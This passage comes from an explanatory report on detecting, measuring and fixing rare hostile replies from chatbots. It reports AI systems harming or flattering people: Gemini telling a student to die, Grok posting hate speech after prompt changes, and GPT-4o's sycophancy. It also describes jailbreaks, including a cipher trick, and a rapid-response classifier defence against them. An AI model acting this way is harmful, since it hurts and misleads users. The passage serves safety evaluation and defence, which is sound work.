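A grader's measured rate m includes the harmful replies it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags. If π is the true rate, r the grader's recall and f its false-positive rate, then

m = r × π + f × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (m − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders, estimating r and f from examples with known labels.

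The table applies it to GPT-5.4's harassment rate of 63.4, for a range of invented error rates. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| False alarms | True rate if recall is 90% | True rate if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4 | 126.8 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 106.8 |
| 30 | 37.1 | 66.8 |
| 50 | 14.9 | 26.8 |
| 70 | −7.3 | −13.2 |

A grader that wrongly flags 50 in 100,000 harmless replies is right about 99.95% of them, but those mistakes would still make up most of the measured 63. With a recall of 90%, the true rate would be about 15. The negative values in the last row are impossible as rates. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula produces them whenever the measured rate is below the false-positive rate. A negative value would mean that the company had overestimated f or drawn an unusually clean sample.

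When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise in a measured rate as suspect. They rerun the grader on the same items and have specialists examine the positives that most influence the result. Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected rate and applies the formula once false alarms reach about a tenth of that rate. By that standard, the harassment rate would need correcting if the grader made more than about 6 false alarms per 100,000. Williams and colleagues report their graders' results without correction.

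Measuring f is hard because people would have to label about 190,000 harmless replies to establish that it is 50 per 100,000, give or take 10. Having them read only the replies the grader flagged is much easier, since 444 replies at a minute each take less than a working day. If they judged 94 to be real harassment, the rate would be 13.4 per 100,000, or 14.9 after dividing by a recall of 90%, the same as in the table. They could also note which users had asked for the abuse, to separate unprovoked hostility from the rest of the category.

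The company can't measure recall by reading only the replies that the grader flagged. It also needs hostile replies that the grader missed, which are hard to find. The examples should come from the same sampling process as the replies being measured, because a grader that does well on clear-cut cases may do worse on real traffic.

The formula becomes unreliable when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the denominator r − f is then small, so a slight error in r or f changes the result a great deal. If the grader flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, as in one batch of transactions in *Catching One in Five*, where the judge's measured rate was zero.

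### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Companies rarely publish estimates of what their safety systems miss in real conversations. One exception is an audit of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. It counted failures to help people at risk, not hostility towards them, but it combined most of the methods described above.

The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash can also offer such resources in its reply. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which a person was at risk and neither safeguard worked. An LLM grader read each of 20,000 randomly selected conversations four times. Psychologists then reviewed the ones the grader flagged but the classifier missed.

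| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Grader runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the grader flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from either safeguard | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The researchers raised the threshold in December because the lower one had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with.

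The paper's main failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. This makes the safeguards look better than they were, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. The classifier alone missed at least 15% of the genuine cases that the grader flagged (80 of at most 536). One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier did not trigger when the user later mentioned only the symbols, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered help.

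Stamatis and colleagues also checked for failures the grader might have missed. In September, 318 conversations had received only one or two flags out of four, too few for the December threshold. None was a failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate in that group at about 0.9%. They then had clinicians review 600 conversations chosen at random from the full 20,000, without seeing the grader's or the classifier's results. Six involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. The grader had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six.

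By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. At that rate, the 20,000 conversations would contain 100 failures, while the audit found three. Six at-risk conversations are also too few to show that the grader rarely misses one, since the 95% confidence interval for its recall starts at 54%. The researchers acknowledge that their random sample may miss rare but serious kinds of failure.

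Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received part of his research funding from the company. According to the paper, the funders had no role in the analysis. The conversations are rightly private, so outsiders can't repeat the review.

A similar audit for hostile replies would be much harder. About 1% of Ash's conversations involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, so a random sample of 600 contained six. The random sample is the only part of the audit that does not depend on the grader. If one reply in a million is hostile, 600 random replies would have about a 0.06% chance of containing any.

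### Conversations that stay out of the sample

Every limit and estimate applies only to the traffic the sample came from. The Ash audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues note that these users may differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the chatbot. Meta's figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, the part of its platforms most like a conversation with an assistant.

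OpenAI's study left out Temporary Chats, opted-out users and business traffic. Suppose a chatbot sends a billion replies a day and similar exclusions cover 200 million of them. If reviewers find no hostile replies in a random sample of 10,000 from the other 800 million, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 240,000 hostile replies among them, with 95% confidence. It gives no limit for the excluded 200 million, because none of those replies could be sampled.

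The company could extend its estimate to the excluded conversations if they were like the others. That assumption would be risky for business traffic, because companies that use the API write their own system prompts. A badly written prompt could cause hostility in only one company's product, and a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations would contain no examples of it.

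## User reports and public complaints

A user who receives a hostile reply can report it directly, so reviewers don't have to search for it among millions of harmless ones. Users can also report replies from conversations that the company leaves out of its samples.

### From the button to an engineer

OpenAI says users can report a ChatGPT reply by tapping the thumbs-down under it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Users can also report through a web form, and anyone who opens a shared conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* Users have to give more information on the form in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content*: a link to the content, a description, the reason it breaks the law or Mistral's rules, and usually a name and email address. Anthropic's Claude has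 thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Google points Gemini users to reporting tools.

Companies publish little about what happens after a user reports a reply. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* mentions automated systems and a trained team, but not how they divide the work.

Software first has to separate reports of hostile replies from complaints about wrong dates and broken code. The category the user chose and any comment they left both help. Rescoring the reply with the output classifier helps less, because that classifier has already let the reply through.

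A different model may also overlook what the user noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that real users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred it just 34% to 54% of the time. These figures are rough, because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and human checks agreed with it only weakly on these conversations. They still suggest that software may give some valid complaints low priority.

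The system groups reports of the same hostile reply. If 500 people report one shared link, they are all reporting a single reply, whereas two users who receive the same insult in separate conversations have received two. Matching reports by wording alone would count those two insults as one reply, so each report needs to identify the conversation in which the reply appeared.

Staff then compare the report with the log. They confirm that the assistant wrote the reply, and read enough of the conversation to see whether the user had asked for it. They also need the model version and system prompt to reproduce the failure. If they delay, the log may be deleted, because companies do not keep every log indefinitely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses Claude conversations, notes that those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating are kept longer than others.

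If a reviewer confirms an unprovoked threat, an engineer should see it at once rather than wait for a second report, because the reporting rates below show that one may never come.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether companies review user reports. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form for EU users to report 20 ChatGPT replies about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent one answer in two weeks and did not identify the report it concerned. The researchers had prompted the replies themselves. OpenAI may have reviewed reports without answering them, but users who hear nothing back have little reason to report another reply.

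### How often people give feedback

Few people rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns, and about 2% of conversations contained any rating. The researchers think the developers had little motivation to interrupt their work, an explanation that would apply equally to a student with an essay to finish.

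The best evidence on what share of bad replies people report comes from Meta's BlenderBot 3, an old research chatbot. Ratings of ordinary replies do not measure this share. BlenderBot 3 users could give a message a thumbs-down and choose a reason from a menu. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) analysed 2.8 million of the chatbot's messages from late 2022. Users flagged 0.10% of them as inappropriate, while paid raters judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate.

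The raters also read messages that users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 45.8% of them to be good, so only about 0.055% of all messages were both flagged and bad. Dividing this by 1.1% gives a reporting rate of about 5%. This is an upper estimate because some of the bad messages may have been off-topic rather than inappropriate. The same calculation gives about 9% for ordinary conversations, leaving out those with a lot of abusive text. BlenderBot's safety filter had let all of these messages through, so the rates apply only to messages the filter missed.

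Users of a commercial assistant may report hostile replies more or less often than BlenderBot's users reported inappropriate ones. BlenderBot's users were trying it out on a demonstration site, and "inappropriate" covers much more than hostility. Someone whose homework helper tells him to die has a stronger reason to report it than someone who reads a crude joke.

Feedback is noisy. Raters disagreed with some flags, and many complaints concern personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone asking the same question. The rest included requests for things like a vegan version of a recipe.

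Praise can be misleading too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for not refusing an improper request. Thumbs-up ratings probably also contributed to GPT-4o's flattery of users in 2025. Average ratings also hide rare failures. In February 2023, Microsoft announced that 71% of ratings for its new Bing chat were thumbs-up (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft*, 2023), but a few hundred threatening replies would not have noticeably changed that figure.

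Xu and colleagues reduced noise in user feedback by discarding feedback from users who often disagreed with a model trained on everyone's feedback. A classifier trained on the remaining feedback was 82.0% accurate, up from 80.7% without this filtering. The method would not help much with hostile replies, because someone who reports one has probably never reported anything before and has no record to check.

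A company can also look for complaints in the messages users send after a chatbot's reply. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each follow-up message, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many turns as had ratings. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. Pasted error messages had looked like anger at first, so the researchers added a second prompt to separate them from the user's own words.

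Estimates of how often users give feedback vary with the data and the definition of feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) found expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of longer WildChat conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, though they counted a rephrased question as negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they labelled.

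### People who do not report

Users who close the window leave no further message to analyse. A third of the conversations in the Google study contained only one user message. In the log, a person who left because of an insult can look the same as one who had no more questions after a good answer. Later behaviour is a weak clue. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study at Apple, found that people delayed or reduced their use of an assistant after unhelpful replies. But people stop using products for many reasons, and the developers' sentiment in the Google study was only weakly correlated with whether they came back.

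Distress may also stop people from reporting. The Australian regulator eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, 47% of those who had used an AI assistant or companion said it had made them feel something negative, such as upset or unsafe. Of these, 4% told the chatbot about it every time, 6% most times and 35% sometimes. Telling the chatbot does not send a report to the company, so the share who filed one was probably smaller.

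In the same survey, 3% of the children who had used such products reported that one had said something offensive, mean or unfair about their gender, race, religion or a similar characteristic. eSafety estimates that around 2 million Australian children have used these products, so 3% would be about 60,000. The survey does not show how many of them had provoked the remark or asked for it.

Other users do not realise that the reply breaks any rules. A programmer told to "get lost" may take it for a joke or a glitch. Even if he opens the menu in ChatGPT, he may not think of rudeness as a "Safety or Legal concern".

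### One report a day

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 hostile replies get past the filter every day, and that users report 1% of them. The company can expect one genuine report a day. The chance of receiving none is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so on more than a third of days nobody complains, although 100 people have received a hostile reply.

Even a doubling of hostile replies is also hard to detect from user reports. The company expects seven reports in a normal week and 14 if the number of hostile replies doubles. If it raised an alarm at 13 or more, it would do so falsely in about 3% of normal weeks and would miss the doubling in 36% of the weeks when it occurred. A much larger failure would show up quickly. At 10,000 hostile replies a day, a genuine report would arrive about every 14 minutes.

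The company also has to find the genuine reports. If users flagged replies as often as BlenderBot's users flagged inappropriate messages, a billion replies a day would produce a million flags, only one of which would concern a hostile reply. Hostile replies would be just ten times as common among flagged replies as in all traffic, because users would report 1% of hostile replies and 0.1% of everything else. ChatGPT's longer menu probably prevents many careless flags, but it may also deter some people with a serious complaint.

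### Estimating what both searches missed

A company that has both user reports and a log review can use the overlap between them to estimate how many hostile replies neither found. This method is called capture-recapture. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches, tags and releases some fish, then later catches a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

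Suppose users report 60 hostile replies over some period, log review finds 40 in the same traffic, and 12 appear in both sets. Users had therefore reported 12 of the 40 replies that the reviewers found, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all hostile replies, the total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂ = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The company knows of 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves about 112 of the estimated 200 unknown. With only 12 cases in both sets, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 140 to 300.

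The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find reported and unreported replies. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the usual assumption for this method, that every case is equally likely to be caught. Hostile replies do not meet that assumption, because "Please die" is more likely than a sarcastic remark both to prompt a report and to score high enough for a reviewer to read it.

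The table shows how large the error can be, with invented numbers. The counts are averages, so they need not be whole.

| | True number | Reported by users | Found in logs | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant replies | 100 | 45 | 25 | 11.25 |
| Subtle replies | 300 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The totals for the two searches and their overlap are the same as before, so the formula again gives 200, but the true number is 400. Nearly all the replies in the overlap are blatant ones, which users report often. Users therefore appear to report 30% of hostile replies, when they report only 15%.

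Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct answers, 100 and 300. But almost half the time, no subtle reply would appear in both sets, and the formula would divide by zero. The same problem arises if users report only 1% of hostile replies, since they would have reported an average of only 0.4 of the 40 cases from the logs.

Reviewing a random sample of logs would give an unbiased estimate of the reporting rate, however selective users are about what they report, because every hostile reply would have the same chance of being reviewed. But hostile replies are so rare that a random sample contains almost none.

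The estimate also becomes too low if staff use reports to decide which logs to read, because this increases the overlap. It becomes too high if they skip conversations that users have already reported, because this reduces the overlap. Webster and Kemp calculate that widely used versions of the formula often give estimates that are too low even when its assumptions hold.

### Screenshots and incident databases

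Many people complain in public instead, as both Yuanbao users did. A post can reach engineers and journalists within hours, while a report may still be waiting for review. But people mostly share shocking or funny replies, so posts are an even more selective sample than reports. They also don't show how many conversations went well.

Screenshots are easy to fake. Anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking one, or tell the assistant to be abusive and crop out the instruction. A screen recording is harder to forge, but it can start after the instruction was given.

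A shared link is better evidence because the company's site displays the conversation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* links to the shared Gemini conversation. Even a link may not reveal everything that influenced the reply, such as a custom persona. Some tools also let users rewrite the assistant's messages, as the LearnLM thread showed. The company's log can settle most of these questions.

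Public databases collect the cases that become known. The AI Incident Database entry on Gemini has a report count of two, which is the number of press articles, not of victims or hostile replies. The database's editors group later events with the same system, causes and harms under the first one as "variants". The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects incidents from the news, has separate entries for the two Yuanbao cases, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* and *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*. Under the AI Incident Database's variant rule, these might count as a single incident.

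Such databases help researchers find cases and compare how companies explained them. Researchers cannot use them to measure how often hostile replies occur, or whether they are becoming more common, because the number of entries also depends on what journalists find newsworthy. The databases' automated content also needs checking. The OECD labels its summaries and classifications of the Yuanbao cases as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database suggests related incidents based on textual similarity, and its suggestions for the Gemini threat include an incident in which a security robot rolled over a child in a mall.

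### Where the rules require a way to report

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires AI apps in its Play store, including chatbots, to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. The policy recommends, but does not require, that developers use these reports to improve their filters, and it sets no deadline for reading them. It is a store rule, not a law, and does not cover a chatbot's website.

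The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, such as Yuanbao. Article 15 requires providers to offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and inform the authorities. Newer Chinese rules on human-like AI cover only services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so an ordinary assistant would normally fall under the 2023 measures alone.

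OpenAI offers its reporting form in the European Union as part of its compliance with the Digital Services Act. In October 2025, the European Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a search engine posing systemic risk, which would bring stricter transparency duties (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*).

Australia's online safety codes and standards require clear ways for users to report problems, and the regulator, eSafety, can also demand figures from companies. eSafety asked four AI companion providers how many user reports they had confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025. For self-harm, Character.AI gave a worldwide total of 642, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Character.AI is the most popular of these with Australian children and had 37 people working on trust and safety, while Nomi had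 nobody dedicated to that work. Nomi's low number may therefore reflect only fewer users or a lack of time to confirm their reports.

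## Fixing a failure quickly, and knowing whether the fix worked

Once staff have confirmed a hostile reply, they can choose from several fixes. The table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest, and the fastest usually cover the fewest cases.

| Fix | What it changes | How far it reaches | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the conversation | One conversation | No further | The user loses the conversation |
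| Block a phrase | Replies with those words | The same wording only | Harmless uses of the phrase |
| Lower the filter's threshold | Replies that scored just under it | Other replies with similar scores | More false alarms in all traffic |
| Edit the system prompt | Every new reply | Whatever the instruction covers, if the model follows it | Behaviour in unrelated conversations |
| Limit conversation length | Long conversations | Any failure that builds up over many turns | Long conversations that people want |
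| Roll back the model | Every new reply | Faults that came with the update | The update's improvements |
| Retrain the classifier | Which replies the filter catches | Similar hostile replies | Harmless text that resembles them |
| Retrain the model | How often it writes such replies | Possibly the whole type of failure | Any other behaviour |

### One conversation or one phrase

After the Gemini message spread, Google said in a statement on X, quoted by Tom's Guide, that it was working to "disable further sharing or continuation of this conversation". This had some value, because at least one other person had continued the student's conversation and received more abuse. But it didn't protect other users whose own conversations might go the same way, and it made it harder for outsiders to test Google's claim that the incident was isolated.

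Blocking a phrase applies to every conversation, but it only catches replies that repeat the same words. A block on "Please die" would miss "the world would be better without you". It would also stop the assistant from quoting the Gemini message to someone who asked about the incident, and a block on "get lost" would interfere with advice for hikers.

A lower threshold doesn't depend on exact wording, but it helps only if the hostile reply scored just under the old threshold. If the classifier gave the reply a score of 0.02, staff would have to lower the threshold so far that the filter flagged much of the ordinary traffic.

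### Editing the instructions

A new system prompt applies to every reply as soon as the company's servers start using it, so it can quickly fix a failure or cause one.

According to xAI (2025), Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which began adding an old set of instructions to the ones Grok received on X. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. To find the cause, they ran ablations (removing parts of a system to see which ones matter) and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid "to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply like a human. Together these led Grok to repeat the hate speech in the threads it was answering. xAI deleted the whole set of added instructions.

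Two months earlier, after an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, xAI had promised stricter reviews of prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team, The Decoder reported. The July instructions came in through a code change, which a review of prompt edits could easily miss.

Deleting a bad instruction does not delete the text that the assistant has already put on the internet, and the assistant may later find that text in a web search. During the failure, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a meme. A week later, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from xAI saying that Grok 4 had searched the web when users asked for its surname and had found the meme. xAI changed the prompts again.

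An instruction added to suppress a behaviour works only as well as the model follows it. Developers already train assistants not to insult people, so a model that insults someone once in a million replies is failing to follow that training. Adding an instruction to be polite might help, but developers would need to test it to find out.

### Bing Chat's five turns

Microsoft tried a blunter method in February 2023, soon after it opened its Bing chatbot to testers. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. It suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

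In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day for Bing Chat users, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start again. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February.

Setting the limit did not require knowing which words or topics caused the trouble, and it would have worked against any failure that needs a long conversation. It would have ended the Gemini conversation well before its twentieth prompt. It might not have helped the man in Xi'an, who made only about five requests.

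Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users still complained, and within days the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had acted on "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. It also added a counter under each reply so that users could see how close they were to the limit. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), the limits rose to 20 and 200 around mid-March and to 30 and 300 on 1 June.

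Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported problems. Either other changes had made long sessions safer by then, or the company had decided to accept some of the risk. Microsoft didn't say in its February posts how many bad replies occurred before or after the limit, so the posts don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from shorter conversations.

### Going back to the previous model

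OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 has the most detailed public timeline. The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout begins, and it reaches everyone on Friday.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching early use and feedback, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving. Late that night they edit the system prompt to reduce the harm.
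- Monday 28 April: they start to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours because they want to keep the service stable.

The prompt edit was a stopgap for the day or so that the rollback took. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one day mattered.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

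The A/B test judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the signals the model learned from. OpenAI thinks training on these ratings probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people. The model's good results on the test were therefore poor evidence that its replies deserved the approval they got.

ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's posts both followed updates that made bad behaviour common. Staff noticed Grok's posts within hours and ChatGPT's flattery within days, and they could find the cause by looking at what had just changed. When a hostile reply occurs once in a million, staff may not know which update introduced it, or whether any did. The previous version may produce the same insult at the same rate, even if nobody has seen it yet. Rolling back would then remove the update's improvements without fixing the failure.

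### One example, a thousand variants

Retraining a classifier usually takes many labelled examples, and a company that has just found a new kind of hostile reply has one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, developed a way around this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. It works as follows:

1. The company finds one successful attack, by checking replies after it has sent them.
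2. A language model summarises how the attack works and writes variants that use the same trick for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
3. The company trains its classifier on the attack, the variants and a set of harmless messages.
4. It resets the threshold so that the system refuses the same share of harmless messages as before.

The researchers tried this with six types of attack on three assistants, all protected by Llama Guard 2, which read the user's message before the assistant answered. Retraining with one example of each type cut the success rate of new attacks of the same type by an average of 99.6%. It also cut the success rate of altered versions of the attacks by 93.6%. One type, for example, hid requests in a simple letter cipher during training and in Morse code during the test.

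Another method, a more sophisticated form of phrase blocking, had a language model write search patterns that matched the known attacks. With only one example of each attack, this reduced new attacks of the same type more than 15-fold, but the patterns did much worse on altered attacks. A company could reasonably block a phrase on the first day and replace the block once it has retrained the classifier.

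Peng and colleagues also tested a method that needs no retraining. It finds the five known attacks most similar to a new message and gives them to the guard model as examples. This method was less effective than retraining but held up better on altered attacks than the search patterns did. The retrained classifier's performance depended heavily on the number of generated variants, so a company with one example should probably generate as many as it can.

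Unprovoked hostility would need a different classifier, one that reads the chatbot's replies, because the user's message contains no attack to recognise. To train it, the company would generate variants of the hostile reply. Starting from the Gemini message, a model could write a thousand menacing replies to questions about history, recipes or spreadsheets. Newer systems such as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier already read both sides of a conversation.

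That should catch a second message in the same style. It would probably do little for "Can't you debug it yourself?", which has neither the vocabulary nor the tone of the Gemini message. Two hostile replies may have nothing in common except that they hurt someone, whereas each of the six attacks was a method people could reuse, and variants of a method resemble each other.

The small effect on harmless messages may not carry over either. Peng and colleagues measured it on WildChat conversations after software had filtered out inappropriate content, and the filter probably removed many of the villains' speeches and angry drafts that cause false alarms. They also trained the classifier on WildChat messages, which probably made it better at recognising them as harmless.

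### Removing the cause from the model

The fixes described so far either leave the model just as likely to write a hostile reply or restore an older model. Retraining can change that tendency, but the results may not arrive until the next model generation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a repair, made because ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The fault was harmless, but the case is useful because OpenAI measured the habit in production from start to finish.

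In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit did not seem alarming, and OpenAI resumed the investigation only when use of the word rose again with GPT-5.4 in 2026. By then, staff could see that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its replies used the word about 78 times as often as other replies did.

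The cause was a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It had also favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to replies outside that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality.

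OpenAI staff added an instruction against goblins to Codex, the company's coding product. The company then published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The instruction had only suppressed the habit, which was still in the model.

Finding the cause of rare hostility would be harder than finding the cause of the "goblin" replies. Software can count the word "goblin" in a billion replies without error, and it appeared often enough to compare groups of users. A handful of insults would be too few to trace to a particular personality, language or system prompt. Retraining is also risky, since each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial separately and the sycophancy seems to have come from the combination.

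### Thirty quiet weeks

When hostile replies are rare, a week without user complaints is weak evidence that a fix worked. If users had been reporting an average of one hostile reply a week and the fix did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports in the following week. Three weeks without reports would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen at all, because an unchanged rate would produce that result only 5% of the time.

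A company would usually want to show more than that. By the rule of three, T quiet weeks put the 95% upper limit at 3/T reports a week. To show that reports have fallen tenfold, from one a week to one every ten weeks, the limit has to be 0.1:

3/T = 0.1, so T = 30.

A test that requires 30 weeks without a report takes about seven months, and a good fix could still fail it. If the rate has fallen exactly tenfold, there will be three reports on average in that time, and only a 5% chance of no reports. Even after a hundredfold drop, there is a 26% chance of at least one report.

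People keep receiving hostile replies during the wait. If users report 1% of them, one report a week means 100 hostile replies a week. A tenfold drop would still leave about 300 over the 30 weeks.

Other things also change in seven months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 within about two months of GPT-5.4, so the company would be waiting for evidence about a model that most people no longer used. A widely shared incident may also lead more users to report what they see, or to try to provoke a repeat, which would hide a real improvement. An ineffective fix is also likely to appear to work, because companies tend to act after an unusual cluster of complaints, and complaints normally fall after such a cluster whether or not anyone has fixed anything.

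### Answering the failed conversation again

A company can get evidence about a fix much sooner by having the assistant answer the failed conversation thousands of times, both before and after the fix. This directly estimates the probability that the conversation produces a hostile reply, without relying on user reports.

The rule of three applies here too. If a share p of the old version's replies were hostile, the new version has to produce about 30/p harmless replies in a row to show a tenfold drop. The table assumes that each reply takes four seconds and that the company generates 100 at once.

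| Hostile replies before the fix | Harmless replies needed afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300 | 12 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 30 million | 2 weeks |

If the fix has reduced hostile replies without ending them, the company can compare the old and new versions' counts. If the old version gave 100 hostile replies in 10,000 attempts and the new one gives 10 in as many attempts, the rate has fallen by a factor of between about 5 and 19, with 95% confidence.

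Engineers can test a fix by rerunning the conversation that went wrong, but only if the old version fails again. If the old version gives 10,000 polite answers, engineers can't conclude that the fix worked when the new version does the same. The failure might not recur because the risk is spread thinly over many conversations, or because the rerun differs from the live product, as it did when Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4's conversations. Engineers therefore need the original system prompt, tools and settings, along with any memory of the user that the assistant had. They may still be unable to reproduce a fault that depended on a temporary condition, such as the one that a Gemini user said went away after a short wait.

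Engineers should also test the fix on variants of the conversation. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could make a harmful answer 10,000 times as likely, so a fix that works on the exact conversation may fail on a similar one. For the Gemini case, engineers could vary the homework topic, the number of earlier prompts, the language and the stray space that one user blamed. They should withhold some variants from whoever is designing the fix, just as Peng and colleagues tested their classifiers on altered attacks. They should also check each variant separately, because an average over 50 variants can hide one that still fails.

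A block on "Please die" will pass every rerun in which the model repeats that phrase, but variants of the conversation that lead to a different insult will show that the block misses it. Engineers should also run a large set of ordinary conversations, including fiction and quarrels, to find out what the fix has broken.

xAI did part of this. After deleting the instructions, it simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and said that these tests were meant to confirm that the problem was gone. It did not say how many replies it generated or how many of the old version's had been hateful. For Grok this hardly matters, because the bad replies had been so common that even a short test would have shown a difference. For a rare failure, those two numbers would be most of the evidence.

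### What Tencent had fixed in January

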